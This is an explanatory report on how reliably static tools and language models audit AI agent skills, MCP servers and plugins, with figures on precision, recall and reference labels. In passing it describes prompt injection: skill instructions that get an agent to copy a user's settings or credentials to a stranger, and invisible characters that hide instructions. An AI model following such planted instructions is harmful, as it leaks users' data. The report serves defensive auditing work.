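# How reliable are AI-assisted security audits of AI agent components?

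## What is audited and how reliability is measured

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, read and write files, and call online services. Most agents can also load components that strangers wrote for tasks such as filling in PDF forms or querying a database. Users download these components much as they install browser extensions. Some components steal passwords and many more contain careless mistakes, so the registries that distribute them and companies that use them run security audits. There are too many components for people to review, so software, including other language models, does most of the auditing.

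The reliability of an AI-assisted security audit depends on how many bad components it catches and how many harmless ones it flags. To interpret either number, readers need to know what the auditor was looking for and who decided which components were bad.

### Skills, MCP servers and plugins

The simplest component is the skill. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the published standard for the format, defines a skill as a folder with at least one file, SKILL.md, which holds a name, a description and instructions in ordinary prose. The folder may also hold scripts and other files. An agent loads the name and description at the start of a session, the full instructions when a task calls for them, and then the scripts and other files as needed.

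An MCP server is a program that offers an agent tools, such as a database query or a weather lookup, through a common interface called the Model Context Protocol. The server describes each tool in natural language, and the model chooses tools based on these descriptions. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server's list of tools to change over time and requires the agent's software to treat a server's notes on how its tools behave as untrusted unless the server is trusted. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that servers that run on the user's machine may have direct access to the system.

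A plugin packages several such parts as one unit. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a plugin can hold skills, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments, such as after every edit). Everything a plugin runs has the user's privileges.

Skills get the same reach less obviously. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Maliciousness* that installing a skill gives its author ongoing influence over an agent that already has access to the command line, files, network and saved credentials, without creating any new privilege. In at least one major agent, the skill format's allowed-tools field removes the confirmation prompt for the tools the author names and leaves every other tool available, even though it looks like a list of permissions. In a sample of 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, half showed evidence that they could run shell commands,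 31% that they could send data over the network and 13% that they could reach credentials. Only 770 declared any tools, and 59% of those understated what they could do.

A skill can contain both code and written instructions, and either can cause harm. A script that copies a password file to a stranger's server is ordinary malware. A sentence in SKILL.md that tells the agent to attach the settings folder to every error report can cause the same kind of theft without malicious code, because the agent does the copying. Text that causes a model to follow instructions its user did not give is called prompt injection. The script and the instructions may also each look harmless, even though the script does something other than what the instructions describe. Most of the material to read is prose. Of the 67,453 skills released in *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), only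 about one in ten came with a code file.

Those skills come from ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that went viral in early 2026. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that the registry had 33,399 listings in March, 65,175 on 22 June and 68,096 on 14 July. Of the listings visible in June, publishers had created 26,229 in March, or about 850 a day. *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports over 1.3 million skills in another directory, skills.sh, on 18 October 2026. One person spending ten minutes on each would need roughly 120 working years to read them. User feedback is too sparse to replace reading each skill, since 78% of ClawHub's June listings had neither a star nor a comment.

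### One skill's way through ClawHub

The skill scald/granola copies a user's meeting notes into local files using the session token already on the user's desktop, which in effect lets it use the user's existing login. Koc and colleagues give it as one example from ClawHub's pipeline as it stood on 31 May 2026, when three scanners examined each skill and a language model then gave the verdict.

**Static analysis** applies fixed rules to the skill's text and code. The rules match dangerous commands, access to credentials, passwords left in a file, or installation from untrusted sources. They don't account for purpose, and a line of code that reads a token can look the same in a malicious script and a legitimate one.

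**VirusTotal** checks files against about seventy antivirus engines and web-reputation services. It detects known malware well, but it is little help when a skill is dangerous because of an instruction it contains or because it has too much authority.

**SkillSpector**, a scanner from NVIDIA, uses fixed rules and a language model to examine a skill's instructions and declared capabilities. It covers what the first two leave out, such as a mismatch between what a skill discloses and what it can do. It does not observe the skill running, and it can miss bundled code. SkillSpector gave scald/granola a risk score of 100, compared with an average of 22.1 for skills whose final verdict was clean.

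**ClawScan**, the last stage, takes these results together with the skill's origin, metadata and any moderation history, and labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. The auditing model was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 99.6% of the skills. It judged scald/granola clean because the skill is open about what it does. ClawScan is meant to weigh the results of three scanners that flag largely different skills, so a skill can receive a high risk score and still be labeled clean. Across the registry, ClawScan labeled 61.9% of skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious.

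People have a limited role in these audits. Koc and colleagues propose human adjudication of disputed cases, but only as future work. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes an existing system of user reports, holds and appeals. According to ClawHub's *Security + Moderation*, an older document that survives in a copy of the project's code, when a static rule matched a malicious signature, the system hid all of that publisher's skills at once, and an administrator could lift the hold after confirming a false alarm. These procedures let people correct wrong flags, but they provide no routine second look at a skill that passed, unless a user reports it.

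The pipeline has also kept changing. In February 2026, OpenClaw relied on VirusTotal alone, automatically approving skills rated benign, adding a warning to suspicious ones and blocking malicious ones. An earlier version of OpenClaw's audit guide still lists VirusTotal, but as supporting evidence. The current version, *Security Audits*, no longer lists it and adds A.I.G, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, alongside SkillSpector and ClawScan. Because A.I.G cannot inspect compiled Python files, ClawHub for now rejects any skill that contains them. An error rate measured in May might therefore be a poor guide to the reliability of the current pipeline.

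### Malicious, vulnerable, or over-privileged

An audit can address at least three questions, and the same component can come out well on one and badly on another.

An audit can check whether a component is malicious, meaning that someone built it to do harm. Antivirus engines exist to detect this, but registries use the word more broadly. ClawHub, for example, rated the browser-automation skill pkiv/browse malicious because it promotes ways around CAPTCHAs and bot detection, which need not harm the person who installs it.

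An audit can check whether a component is vulnerable, meaning that it has a flaw someone else could exploit, though its author may be honest. Gao and colleagues collected four scanners' reports on a skill called voice-message, which has an agent generate audio and call the messaging service Feishu/Lark. The skill passes an access token as part of a typed command, where other programs may read it or log files may record it. Snyk rated this a high-severity risk and blocked the skill. SkillSpector passed it with a medium-severity finding about missing user warnings. Socket and Agent Trust Hub passed it with no finding about the token.

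An audit can check whether a component asks for more authority than its purpose needs. The classical standard is the principle of least privilege, under which every program should run with the fewest privileges it needs to finish the job. *SkillScope* (2026) defines an action as over-privileged if it exceeds the authority given by the user's prompt or if the task doesn't need it. The same action by the same skill can therefore be legitimate for one request and excessive for another. A registry can't apply this test because it audits a skill before anyone has given it a task. ClawHub instead checks for what OpenClaw calls coherence, meaning that a skill's name, summary, requested authority and contents fit what users would reasonably expect.

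The number of skills flagged depends heavily on what an audit looks for. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, seven in ten skills had at least one elevated capability, about a quarter had serious exposure, and one in twenty was judged to have malicious intent or was suspected of it. If a study scores a scanner that flags broad authority against a list of malware, the scanner will appear to produce many false positives, even when every skill it flags does have broad authority.

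### Recall, precision and agreement

The standard measures all come from one small table. In the invented example below, a registry holds 1,000 skills, 50 of which are actually bad, and an auditor flags 135.

| | Truly bad | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 (true positives, TP) | 95 (false positives, FP) | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives, FN) | 855 (true negatives, TN) | 865 |
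| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

- Prevalence, the share of all skills that are bad: (TP + FN) / total = 50 / 1,000 = 5%.
- Recall, the share of bad skills that the auditor flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 40 / 50 = 80%.
- False positive rate, the share of harmless skills that it flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 95 / 950 = 10%.
- Precision, the share of flags that are correct: TP / (TP + FP) = 40 / 135, or about 30%.

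Because harmless skills outnumber bad ones nineteen to one, an auditor that catches 80% of bad skills and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones is wrong in about 70% of its flags. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, falls further as bad skills get rarer.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would give. The formula is κ = (A − C) / (1 − C), where A is the share of cases on which they agree and C is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at its usual rates. The raters can be two people, two scanners or, as here, an auditor and the reference label, which a study treats as correct. In the table they agree on 40 + 855 of 1,000 skills, so A is 0.895. By chance both would choose "bad" in 0.135 × 0.05 of cases and "harmless" in 0.865 × 0.95, so C is about 0.83. Kappa is then about 0.39, much lower than the raw agreement of 0.895.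 An auditor that never flagged anything would agree with the reference label 95% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

Recall is the hardest of these to measure on a real registry, because the missed threats are scattered among thousands of components that passed. Pandey and colleagues drew 140 listings at random from those their own pipeline had marked benign, and reviewers read every file. They found no threats, so with 95% confidence, less than about 2.1% of the listings marked benign are missed threats. The pipeline marked some 6,000 listings benign, so 2.1% would be about 126 missed threats, compared with roughly 315 listings it flagged. Recall, the share of all threats that the pipeline flagged, could therefore be as low as 71% even if all 315 flags were correct.

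### Where the reference label comes from

All of these measures depend on the columns of the table being correct, but the reference labels that studies use to fill them in vary widely in quality.

Planted flaws provide the strongest ground truth for testing an auditor. A researcher inserts a defect or a theft routine into a working component, and so knows for certain that the auditor should find it. But the researcher may not know about flaws the component already had. If the auditor reports one of those, the test counts the correct report as a false positive.

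Labels can also come from observed behaviour. Pandey and colleagues describe an earlier study whose researchers ran 4,287 suspicious skills in isolated containers, with fake credentials as bait, and confirmed 157 as malicious. Sending a fake password to a stranger is strong evidence that a skill is malicious, but a skill that behaves well during the test may behave differently elsewhere, so "malicious" labels are much more reliable than "harmless" ones. The researchers had also used static analysis to select the 4,287 from 98,380 skills, so any malicious skills it missed never got a label.

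Adjudicated human judgement is a weaker standard than both for malice, but it may be the best available for excessive authority, because deciding whether a component has more authority than its purpose needs is itself a judgement. In Xiong and Zhang's study, two annotators independently labelled 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' output, then resolved their disagreements by discussion. They flagged 69 skills and left 111 unflagged. Their codebook defined a flag as a definite concern that warranted human review, including concerns about privacy or money, so a scanner's recall against these labels does not measure its recall for malware.

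Another model's verdict is the weakest kind of label, but large datasets rely on it because it is the cheapest. Koc and colleagues call ClawScan's verdicts a "silver" standard and warn against treating them as truth. SkillSpector depends partly on a language model and ClawScan's verdict comes from one, so the two may agree because they work in similar ways, not because one independently confirms the other. In the invented table, suppose the model that supplies the labels misses the same ten bad skills as the auditor. Those ten would be counted as harmless, and the auditor's measured recall would rise from 80% (40 of 50) to 100% (40 of 40), even though all ten would still be on the registry.

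## Static analysis: what fixed rules catch and miss

Static analysis usually comes first in an audit because it takes little compute and the same rules generally give the same result on the same files. It examines the component without running it. Programmers have used static tools on ordinary software for decades, so most of the evidence about the tools' errors comes from that software and from the registries that distribute code libraries, and much less exists for skills and MCP servers.

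### Pattern matching and taint analysis

The simplest rules match patterns in text, such as a call to a function that programmers often misuse. Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, call this syntactic analysis. In semantic analysis, the tool builds a model of how the program runs and passes data around, then checks it. Taint analysis is a semantic technique that marks data from an untrusted source and traces whether it reaches a dangerous operation, called a sink. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analyzers, found that tracing the flow of data is the most common technique.

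The harmless Python script below prints the date, asks for a file name and counts the lines in that file.

```python
1  import subprocess
2  subprocess.run("date", shell=True)
3  name = input("File: ")
4  if name in ["notes.txt", "todo.txt"]:
5      subprocess.run("wc -l " + name, shell=True)
```

Lines 2 and 5 pass text to the computer's command line. This is risky when a stranger supplies part of the text, because they could add a second command after the file name. It is safe here because line 4 accepts only two names.

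A pattern rule that flags every `shell=True` raises false alarms on lines 2 and 5. A taint rule doesn't flag line 2, because the text there is fixed. It marks `name` as untrusted on line 3 and tracks it to line 5, where it also raises a false alarm unless it treats line 4 as an adequate check.

Small changes to the script can make either rule miss a flaw. Suppose the programmer makes the script vulnerable by deleting the check on line 4, and also changes line 5 to run the command with `os.system`. The pattern rule no longer matches line 5, but the taint rule still catches the flaw if `os.system` is on its list of dangerous operations. If the programmer instead keeps the original line 5 and weakens line 4 to `if name != "":`, which rejects only an empty answer, the pattern rule flags the flaw, but a taint rule that accepts any check as adequate misses it. The taint rule can also fail to track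 `name` if the script saves it to a file and another script reads it back.

The same method can look for theft. The source is then a password or key, and the sink is a request to the network.

### Known flaws in ordinary software

Three studies tested static tools on real vulnerabilities. Lipp and colleagues ran six analyzers on 27 open-source programs, nearly all written in C, with 192 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. In *Comparison and Evaluation on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Java*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran seven free tools on 165 Java programs with one known vulnerability each, and then on their repaired versions. In *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review*, Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024) used 815 code changes that had each contributed to a vulnerability in a C or C++ project, which is closer to what a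 reviewer sees when new code arrives.

| Study | What counted as a find | Best single tool | Tools combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipp and colleagues | Any warning in an affected function | 53% | 70% |
| Lipp and colleagues | A warning of the right class in an affected function | 30% | 43% |
| Charoenwet and colleagues | Any warning in a vulnerable function | 52% | 78% |
| Li and colleagues | A warning of the right type in the vulnerable function | 12.7% | 29.1% |

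If any warning in a vulnerable function counts as a detection, a tool gets credit for flagging an unrelated problem there. Charoenwet and colleagues read 400 of the warnings that fell inside vulnerable functions. Only 7% concerned the vulnerability and pointed to a relevant line, 17% did only one of these, and 76% did neither. Their 52% and 78% are therefore better read as upper limits on recall.

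Combining tools helps because they find different things. Only 6% of the code changes in Charoenwet and colleagues' study drew a warning from the same four tools, and no Java vulnerability was caught by all four of the best Java tools. Combining tools also gives reviewers more code to read. Lipp and colleagues couldn't count false alarms, because nobody knows every flaw in a real program, so they counted flagged functions. In the most lenient scoring, their best combination found 34 more vulnerabilities than the best single tool and flagged 15 percentage points more of the 55,203 functions. That is about 240 extra functions to read for each extra vulnerability.

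More elaborate analysis did not reliably find more vulnerabilities. Flawfinder, a pattern matcher, found about as many of the C vulnerabilities as CodeQL, a semantic tool, when flagging one affected function counted as finding the vulnerability. It also flagged fewer functions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CodeQL, which produced no results for one group of programs after running for two weeks and so scored zero on 59 of the 192 vulnerabilities. But Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in Java, where Horusec, which matches text patterns, found 21 vulnerabilities and CodeQL found 11.

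Li and colleagues also examined why the tools missed the other 117 vulnerabilities. Only three had no rule in any tool. In 90 to 97 cases, rules existed but were too weak for real code. One CodeQL rule looks for path traversal, a flaw that lets a user reach files outside the intended folder. It treats a path as safe once the program has checked it in any way, much like the weakened line 4 above. To catch another missed flaw, a tool had to follow a user's file path from the part of the program that stored it to the part that used it. *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (2024) cites earlier work that instead found that most missed defects either had no rule aimed at them or were specific to what the program did. New rules would help with the first kind of miss, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that having a rule for a type of flaw is weak evidence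 that a tool will catch it.

### Do the warnings track the flaw?

If a tool gives the same warning after a programmer repairs the flaw, the warning was probably either about something else or based on a rule too coarse to distinguish repaired code from flawed code. In Li and colleagues' study, SpotBugs with a security plugin found 17 vulnerabilities and still reported 16 of them in the repaired programs. CodeQL still reported 5 of its 11, and Horusec 6 of its 21.

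Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) ran a much larger test of this kind in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*. They ran three releases of CodeQL, three of Infer and one configuration of Semgrep on 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ code from 1,116 projects. Half the snapshots were from before a security fix and half from after. A snapshot counted as flagged if the tool reported anything relevant in the files the fix changed.

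| Tool | Vulnerable snapshots flagged | Repaired snapshots flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2021 release | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| CodeQL, 2026 release | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Infer 1.1 | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Infer 1.2 | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Infer 1.3 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% |

CodeQL's recall and false positive rate both almost tripled between 2021 and 2026. Of the seven setups, only Infer 1.2 flagged vulnerable code noticeably more often than repaired code, and the next release no longer did.

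This test is severe because the two versions of a file may differ by only a few lines, and the repaired version may contain other real flaws that deserve a warning. It shows that recall alone can make a tool look much better at finding a particular flaw than it is, though it does not show that the warnings are worthless. When Tang and colleagues inspected the warnings behind the largest drops in score within individual projects, only 6 of 39 from CodeQL and 2 of 620 from Infer touched a line that the repair had changed.

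They also found that although every Semgrep run reported success, the logs recorded a timeout or trouble reading the code in 79% of cases. An auditor who sees "no findings" may be looking at code that the tool never properly analyzed.

### Malicious packages

Static rules do much better against malware in package registries such as npm (JavaScript) and PyPI (Python). *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) tested scanners on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 harmless packages. GuardDog caught 89.9% of the malicious ones, and 97.0% of its flags were correct. One likely reason is that code that steals data has to do something conspicuous, such as reading a password and sending it away, while a vulnerability is often just a missing check. The test may also be easier than real use, because malware collections contain only packages that someone has already caught.

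GuardDog checks for data flowing from a sensitive source to the network and exempts a list of legitimate installation scripts. Simpler rules produce far more false positives. Packj's static rules caught 98.7% of the malicious packages but also flagged 6,234 of the 7,288 harmless ones. OSSGadget matches keywords such as "curl", the name of a common download program. In a separate test in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026), it produced 734 false positives on 953 harmless npm packages.

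Even GuardDog's precision would be much lower on a live registry. It achieved 97.0% precision on a test set where nearly half the packages were malicious, which corresponds to a false positive rate of about 2.5%. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) monitored 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days and found malware in about one in 1,000. If GuardDog had the same recall and false positive rate at that prevalence, its precision would be about 3.5%, or about 27 false alarms for every malicious package it caught.

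It is also hard to decide how much of a package to scan. A Python package can contain a file called setup.py that runs during installation, and many attackers put their code there. According to *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023), scanners that read only this file miss attacks that start later, when a program loads or uses the package. But Chainguard's *Hunting malware on package repositories* reports that false positive rates rise when tools read every file. The rates range from 15% to 97% across the tools it covers. The median harmless package drew at most three alerts when the tools scanned only setup.py, and between 10 and 85, depending on the tool, when they scanned all its Python files. Network requests and file operations, which are suspicious in an installation script, are ordinary in the rest of a program.

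Classifiers trained on examples can raise far fewer false alarms than hand-written rules. The detector in *One Detector Fits All*, tuned to a false positive rate of 0.1%, raised about two false alarms a day on PyPI. *MalGuard* (2025) flagged 144 of 64,348 new PyPI packages, and reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious. Of the 31 false alarms, 25 were harmless test demos that made network requests or ran commands. Neither trial measured how much malware the detector missed.

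### From packages to skills

Skills often connect an agent to an outside service, so many of them do what rules for detecting data theft look for. Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Agent Skills*, describe a library of 163 skills for research tasks such as analysing genomes and searching chemical databases. They publish the output of a third-party scanner that combines rules with a language model. The scan of 24 August 2026 passed 147 skills as safe and produced 988 findings, 34 of them critical. Three rules that fire when a package both reads an environment variable and makes a network call produced 28 of the critical findings.

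Users often keep access keys in environment variables, which are named settings that programs on a computer can read. A skill that searches a paid database has to read the user's key and send it to the database. Eight of the 11 skills with a critical finding openly name such a key in their header. The library's maintainers call this pattern a systematic false positive, and when they reviewed an earlier scan from July, they dismissed all 33 of its critical findings. However, they were judging their own library and had not yet reviewed the August findings.

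The rules matched real behavior, since these skills do read a key and contact a server. A skill that steals the key does the same, and its code may differ from a legitimate version only in the web address. Taint analysis can't distinguish the two either, because both send the key over the network. To tell them apart, an auditor has to know which service issued the key, who runs the address, and whether the user would expect the skill to contact it. The skill's description contains some of this information, but a fixed rule can't interpret it, and an attacker can lie in it.

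A list of approved pairs of keys and addresses would remove many of these alarms, as GuardDog's list does for installation scripts. But someone would have to add every new service to the list, and a thief with an account on an approved service could still receive stolen data there.

Other scanners show the same weakness. ramimac.me's *Claude Code Skills Scanner Benchmark* ran eight skill scanners with their language models switched off and examined the five skills each ranked most dangerous. None of the 40 results was malicious. In 31, the scanner correctly matched a pattern that had a legitimate purpose, and the other nine were plain errors. About a dozen of the 40 were security tools, flagged because they describe the attacks they look for. One scanner searched for invisible characters, which can hide instructions from a human reader, and mostly found the invisible codes that control how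 emoji appear. AI agents made these judgements from each skill's main file, so the exact split is uncertain. The ranking also favoured long files with many matches, and the results don't measure precision further down the lists.

Natural-language instructions are harder to check with fixed rules. Taint analysis follows paths through code, but a sentence that tells the agent to send files somewhere contains no function call to trace. A pattern rule can search for suspicious phrases, but an attacker can reword the request, and a harmless skill may use the same phrases in a warning.

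A scanner that reads only SKILL.md has a similar problem to one that reads only setup.py. In Kassis and colleagues' library, it would miss the 84% of the documentation, measured in tokens, that is in separate reference files.

Rules that compare skills with one another can also go wrong. Of the 988 findings, 449 concerned pairs or groups of skills. Most of these came from a rule that looks for skills with complementary descriptions, on the theory that one might pass data to the next, but the rule relies on common function words. Kassis and colleagues found that it flagged 301 pairs, none of them among the 20 pairs with the most similar descriptions, and that one finding included nearly every skill that reads data in a possible chain.

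### Why noisy tools go unused

False alarms take time to review, and they may also lead people to stop using the tool. PyPI introduced experimental malware checks in 2020 and later abandoned them. Chainguard interviewed a PyPI administrator and a developer of the checks, and concluded that false positives matter more than misses for a registry. Dark Reading reports that PyPI receives about 20,000 releases a week, and quotes a researcher as saying that a useful scanner would need a false positive rate of around 0.01%, even if it then missed some malware. At that volume, this rate would produce about two false alarms a week, while GuardDog's rate on npm packages would produce about 500.

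Developers checking their own code also find static tools easier to install than to act on. Lipp and colleagues cite a survey in which 77% of 168,214 open-source projects used at least one such tool. Charoenwet and colleagues calculated how much code reviewers would read before reaching the first vulnerable function if they used the warnings to decide which functions to read first. With CodeQL's warnings and the best ranking method, reviewers would read 13% less than with no ranking. If they started with the functions that had the most Flawfinder warnings, they would read 8% more, even though Flawfinder had the highest recall of the five tools. Ranking by severity, which developers tend to do, generally helped least.

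Kassis and colleagues' library has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. It had 988 findings for 163 skills, and the latest review covered a scan from four weeks earlier. The maintainers ask users to check a finding against the skill before acting on it. Their July review confirmed one real problem, which they have since fixed. A different rule with "exfiltration" in its name had flagged it, and a user who had learned to dismiss exfiltration warnings would probably have dismissed this one too.

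## Language models as auditors of ordinary code

Unlike fixed rules, a language model can read a comment, work out a function's purpose and notice that the code does something else. The best evidence on how reliably models do this comes from ordinary software, where researchers have thousands of catalogued flaws to test against. Nearly all of those flaws are accidental, so the results apply better to vulnerable components than to malicious ones.

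### Snippets, warnings and whole repositories

The simplest way to use a model is to show it one function and ask whether the function is vulnerable. The answer is easy to score, but whether a few lines of code are safe often depends on the code around them. In the file-counting script shown earlier, line 5 is harmless only because line 4 limits the file names, so a model given only line 5 would lack the information needed to judge it. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports high false positive rates for eight frontier models on source code datasets made up of single functions.

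A model can also triage a static tool's warnings. OpenAI's *Combining security scanners with the Agents SDK* (2026) describes a workflow in which two static tools, Semgrep and Bandit, produce warnings and a manager agent picks specialist agents to investigate the code behind each warning. Triage can remove false alarms but can't recover flaws that the static tool never flagged. The best single tool in Li and colleagues' Java study missed 87% of the vulnerabilities, so even a perfect model triaging its warnings would miss them too.

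The most ambitious use is to give an agent the whole repository and let it search. The agent chooses which files to read and traces suspected flaws across them. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes an open-source framework that audits web projects with agents. If an agent can run the program, it can also try to build an input that triggers the flaw. A reproducible crash is much better evidence than a model's assessment, but some flaws, such as two parts of a program writing to the same memory at once, may not show up in a test run.

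### Inflated early scores

*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the early benchmarks for testing models on single functions were badly flawed. Researchers had built large datasets by collecting code changes that fixed a vulnerability and labeling every function in those changes as vulnerable. But programmers often tidy up neighboring code in the same change. Ding and colleagues checked a sample from one widely used dataset and found that only 24% of the functions labeled vulnerable really were. In another dataset, 18.9% of the test examples also appeared in the training data, so a model could score well by remembering them.

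PrimeVul, a dataset of vulnerable and safe code, has stricter labels than earlier datasets, no exact duplicates, and test code newer than the training code. One model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 68.26% on an older dataset and 3.09% on PrimeVul. In a test that paired vulnerable functions with their repaired versions, GPT-4 did no better than random guessing at telling the two apart.

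By 2025, coding agents could find vulnerabilities in real applications, but with many false positives. Semgrep, which sells a static analyzer, ran two agents on 11 large open-source Python web applications for *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), and its researchers reviewed all 445 findings. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4, found 46 real vulnerabilities with 14% precision, and Codex, running o4-mini, found 21 with 18% precision. Precision varied widely between applications. When Claude Code looked for places where one user could reach another user's records, all ten of its findings in one application were correct and all seven in another were wrong. Semgrep could not measure recall.

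Both sets of results describe models that are now well out of date.

### Recall on known flaws

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the most careful measurement of current models' recall, in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* They collected 265 code changes from nine projects written in C, C++ or Rust, including Firefox, OpenSSL and the download tool curl. Each change had introduced a vulnerability or, in seven cases, had failed to remove one. An agent saw the change and the rest of the repository, with no hint about the flaw and no web access. It got credit only if it correctly explained the flaw's cause, even if it flagged the right place.

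| Model | Recall | Changes with no finding reported |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 5 |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | 14 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | 41 |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% | 42 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 53 |

The differences among the top four models are too small to be statistically meaningful. Models seem to be improving quickly, though. GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol missed, and missed only four that the older model found. But there were 23 flaws that none of the eight models found.

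In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a different problem in a file that contained the flaw. For example, one change to curl left a request pointing at memory that the program had already released. All eight agents reported something in the affected file, but four called it a memory leak and three called it a logic bug. The lenient scoring in some of the static analysis studies would have counted these as finds, but a developer who fixed the supposed leak might well leave the real flaw in place.

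Yang and colleagues also ran the agents on repaired versions of the changes. Scoring by location alone would have credited about three in four of these scans with finding a flaw that was no longer there. When an agent's only finding on the flawed version correctly explained the flaw, the agent reported nothing on the repaired version almost half the time, compared with about one time in six when that finding was wrong.

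These recall figures depend on both the model and the software that runs it. OpenAI's Codex Security plugin lowered GPT-5.6 sol's recall from 55.8% to 47.5%, mostly because the agent more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 points, at about ten times the typical cost. With the harness, the model found six of the flaws that all eight models had missed, but each of those six reports contained more than a dozen findings to read.

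The scoring has some weak points. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the explanations, including its own. A second judge agreed with it on 96.9% of the reports that contained findings, but was also a Claude model. Yang and colleagues did not measure precision because the changes may contain other real flaws.

Reviewing a change is also easier than searching a repository, because the agent knows where to start. *VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents whole repositories, along with the title and description of a published security advisory, and asked them to locate the flaw. On the 31 advisories whose flaws involved the longest path through the code, three open-weight models found between two and seven, depending on the model and the software running it. The test was strict, since agents had to name both ends of the path to within five lines, and it did not include the strongest commercial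 models. But the agents were told what the flaw was, which an agent auditing an unfamiliar component would not be.

### Precision after human review

Precision has improved far more clearly since 2025. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its Claude models find in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms working for the company had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009, or 94.2%, to be valid.

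Anthropic gives priority to reviewing the findings that look most severe, so the reviewed findings are not a random sample. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), "valid" findings include duplicates and real bugs that the software's maintainers are unlikely to fix. Maintainers may leave a bug unfixed, for example, because it involves a kind of attack that the project doesn't try to prevent.

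The models are less reliable at judging how serious a flaw is. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 1,752 findings that its Mythos Preview model had rated high or critical. Reviewers judged 90.6% of them valid but only 62.4% high or critical. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity also doubts the reported share of valid findings, because Anthropic's public ledger then listed 245 findings as withdrawn and only 202 as fixed. Those counts are weaker evidence, since Anthropic also withdraws entries that duplicate known issues or whose details it has edited, and fixes take time.

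In the curl project, the measured accuracy of an AI audit depended heavily on whether ordinary bugs counted as correct findings. The project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that an Anthropic scanning service reported 45 vulnerabilities to the project in November 2026. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the remaining report was wrong and proposed a patch that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. So 91% of the reports identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. curl is an unusually hard case because people and tools have audited it for decades and the maintainers had recently raised their threshold for calling something a vulnerability.

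### Exploitable flaws in MCP servers

In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser of the security company Trend Micro searched for flaws in agent components themselves. They used AI agents to examine more than 19,000 open-source MCP server repositories, then filtered the results.

| Step | Who judged | What they examined | What they kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Gemini agent | Over 19,000 repositories | 17,558 candidate flaws |
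| Self-check | The same model, with a more critical prompt | All 17,558 candidates | Just over 15,000 |
| Second model | Claude Haiku 4.5 agent | A random 2,287 of those | 438 |
| Human review | The researchers | All 438 | 93 exploitable flaws |

The 93 exploitable flaws are 4.1% of the 2,287 sampled candidates. This does not mean that 4.1% of MCP servers are exploitable. The self-check removed less than 15% of the candidates, while the second model, which also had tools for reading the source code, rejected 81% of those it was given. Only about one in five of the candidates it kept was exploitable.

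Many of the rejected reports described the code correctly, but a flaw is exploitable only if an attacker can reach it and gain something they didn't already have. In some cases, the agent had found a way to slip extra commands into a database query and change the data, but the server already let its users change that data. In others, the flaw was in a server that takes input only from programs on the same machine, so an attacker would usually need access to the machine first. Oliveira and Fiser found that the agent had ignored this kind of context in 56.4% of the 438 reports. Another 17% were about servers with no login system, which the researchers had told the agent to ignore.

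Whether a flaw is exploitable depends on what reviewers assume about the attacker. Oliveira and Fiser point out that someone who took over the service connecting an agent to its model could use that service to attack a local server, so some flaws they set aside could still matter. Prompt injection raises a similar problem, because a stranger's text can influence what the model sends to the server.

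The sweep is a poor basis for estimating how many flaws exist. Oliveira and Fiser multiply 4.1% by 19,000 repositories to get about 770, but the 4.1% is a share of candidates. Multiplying it by the roughly 15,000 candidates gives about 610 exploitable flaws. Nobody reviewed the 1,849 candidates that the second model rejected. If that model caught only 60% of the exploitable flaws it reviewed, the lowest rate the researchers consider, the total would be about 1,000. Neither total includes flaws that the first agent did not flag.

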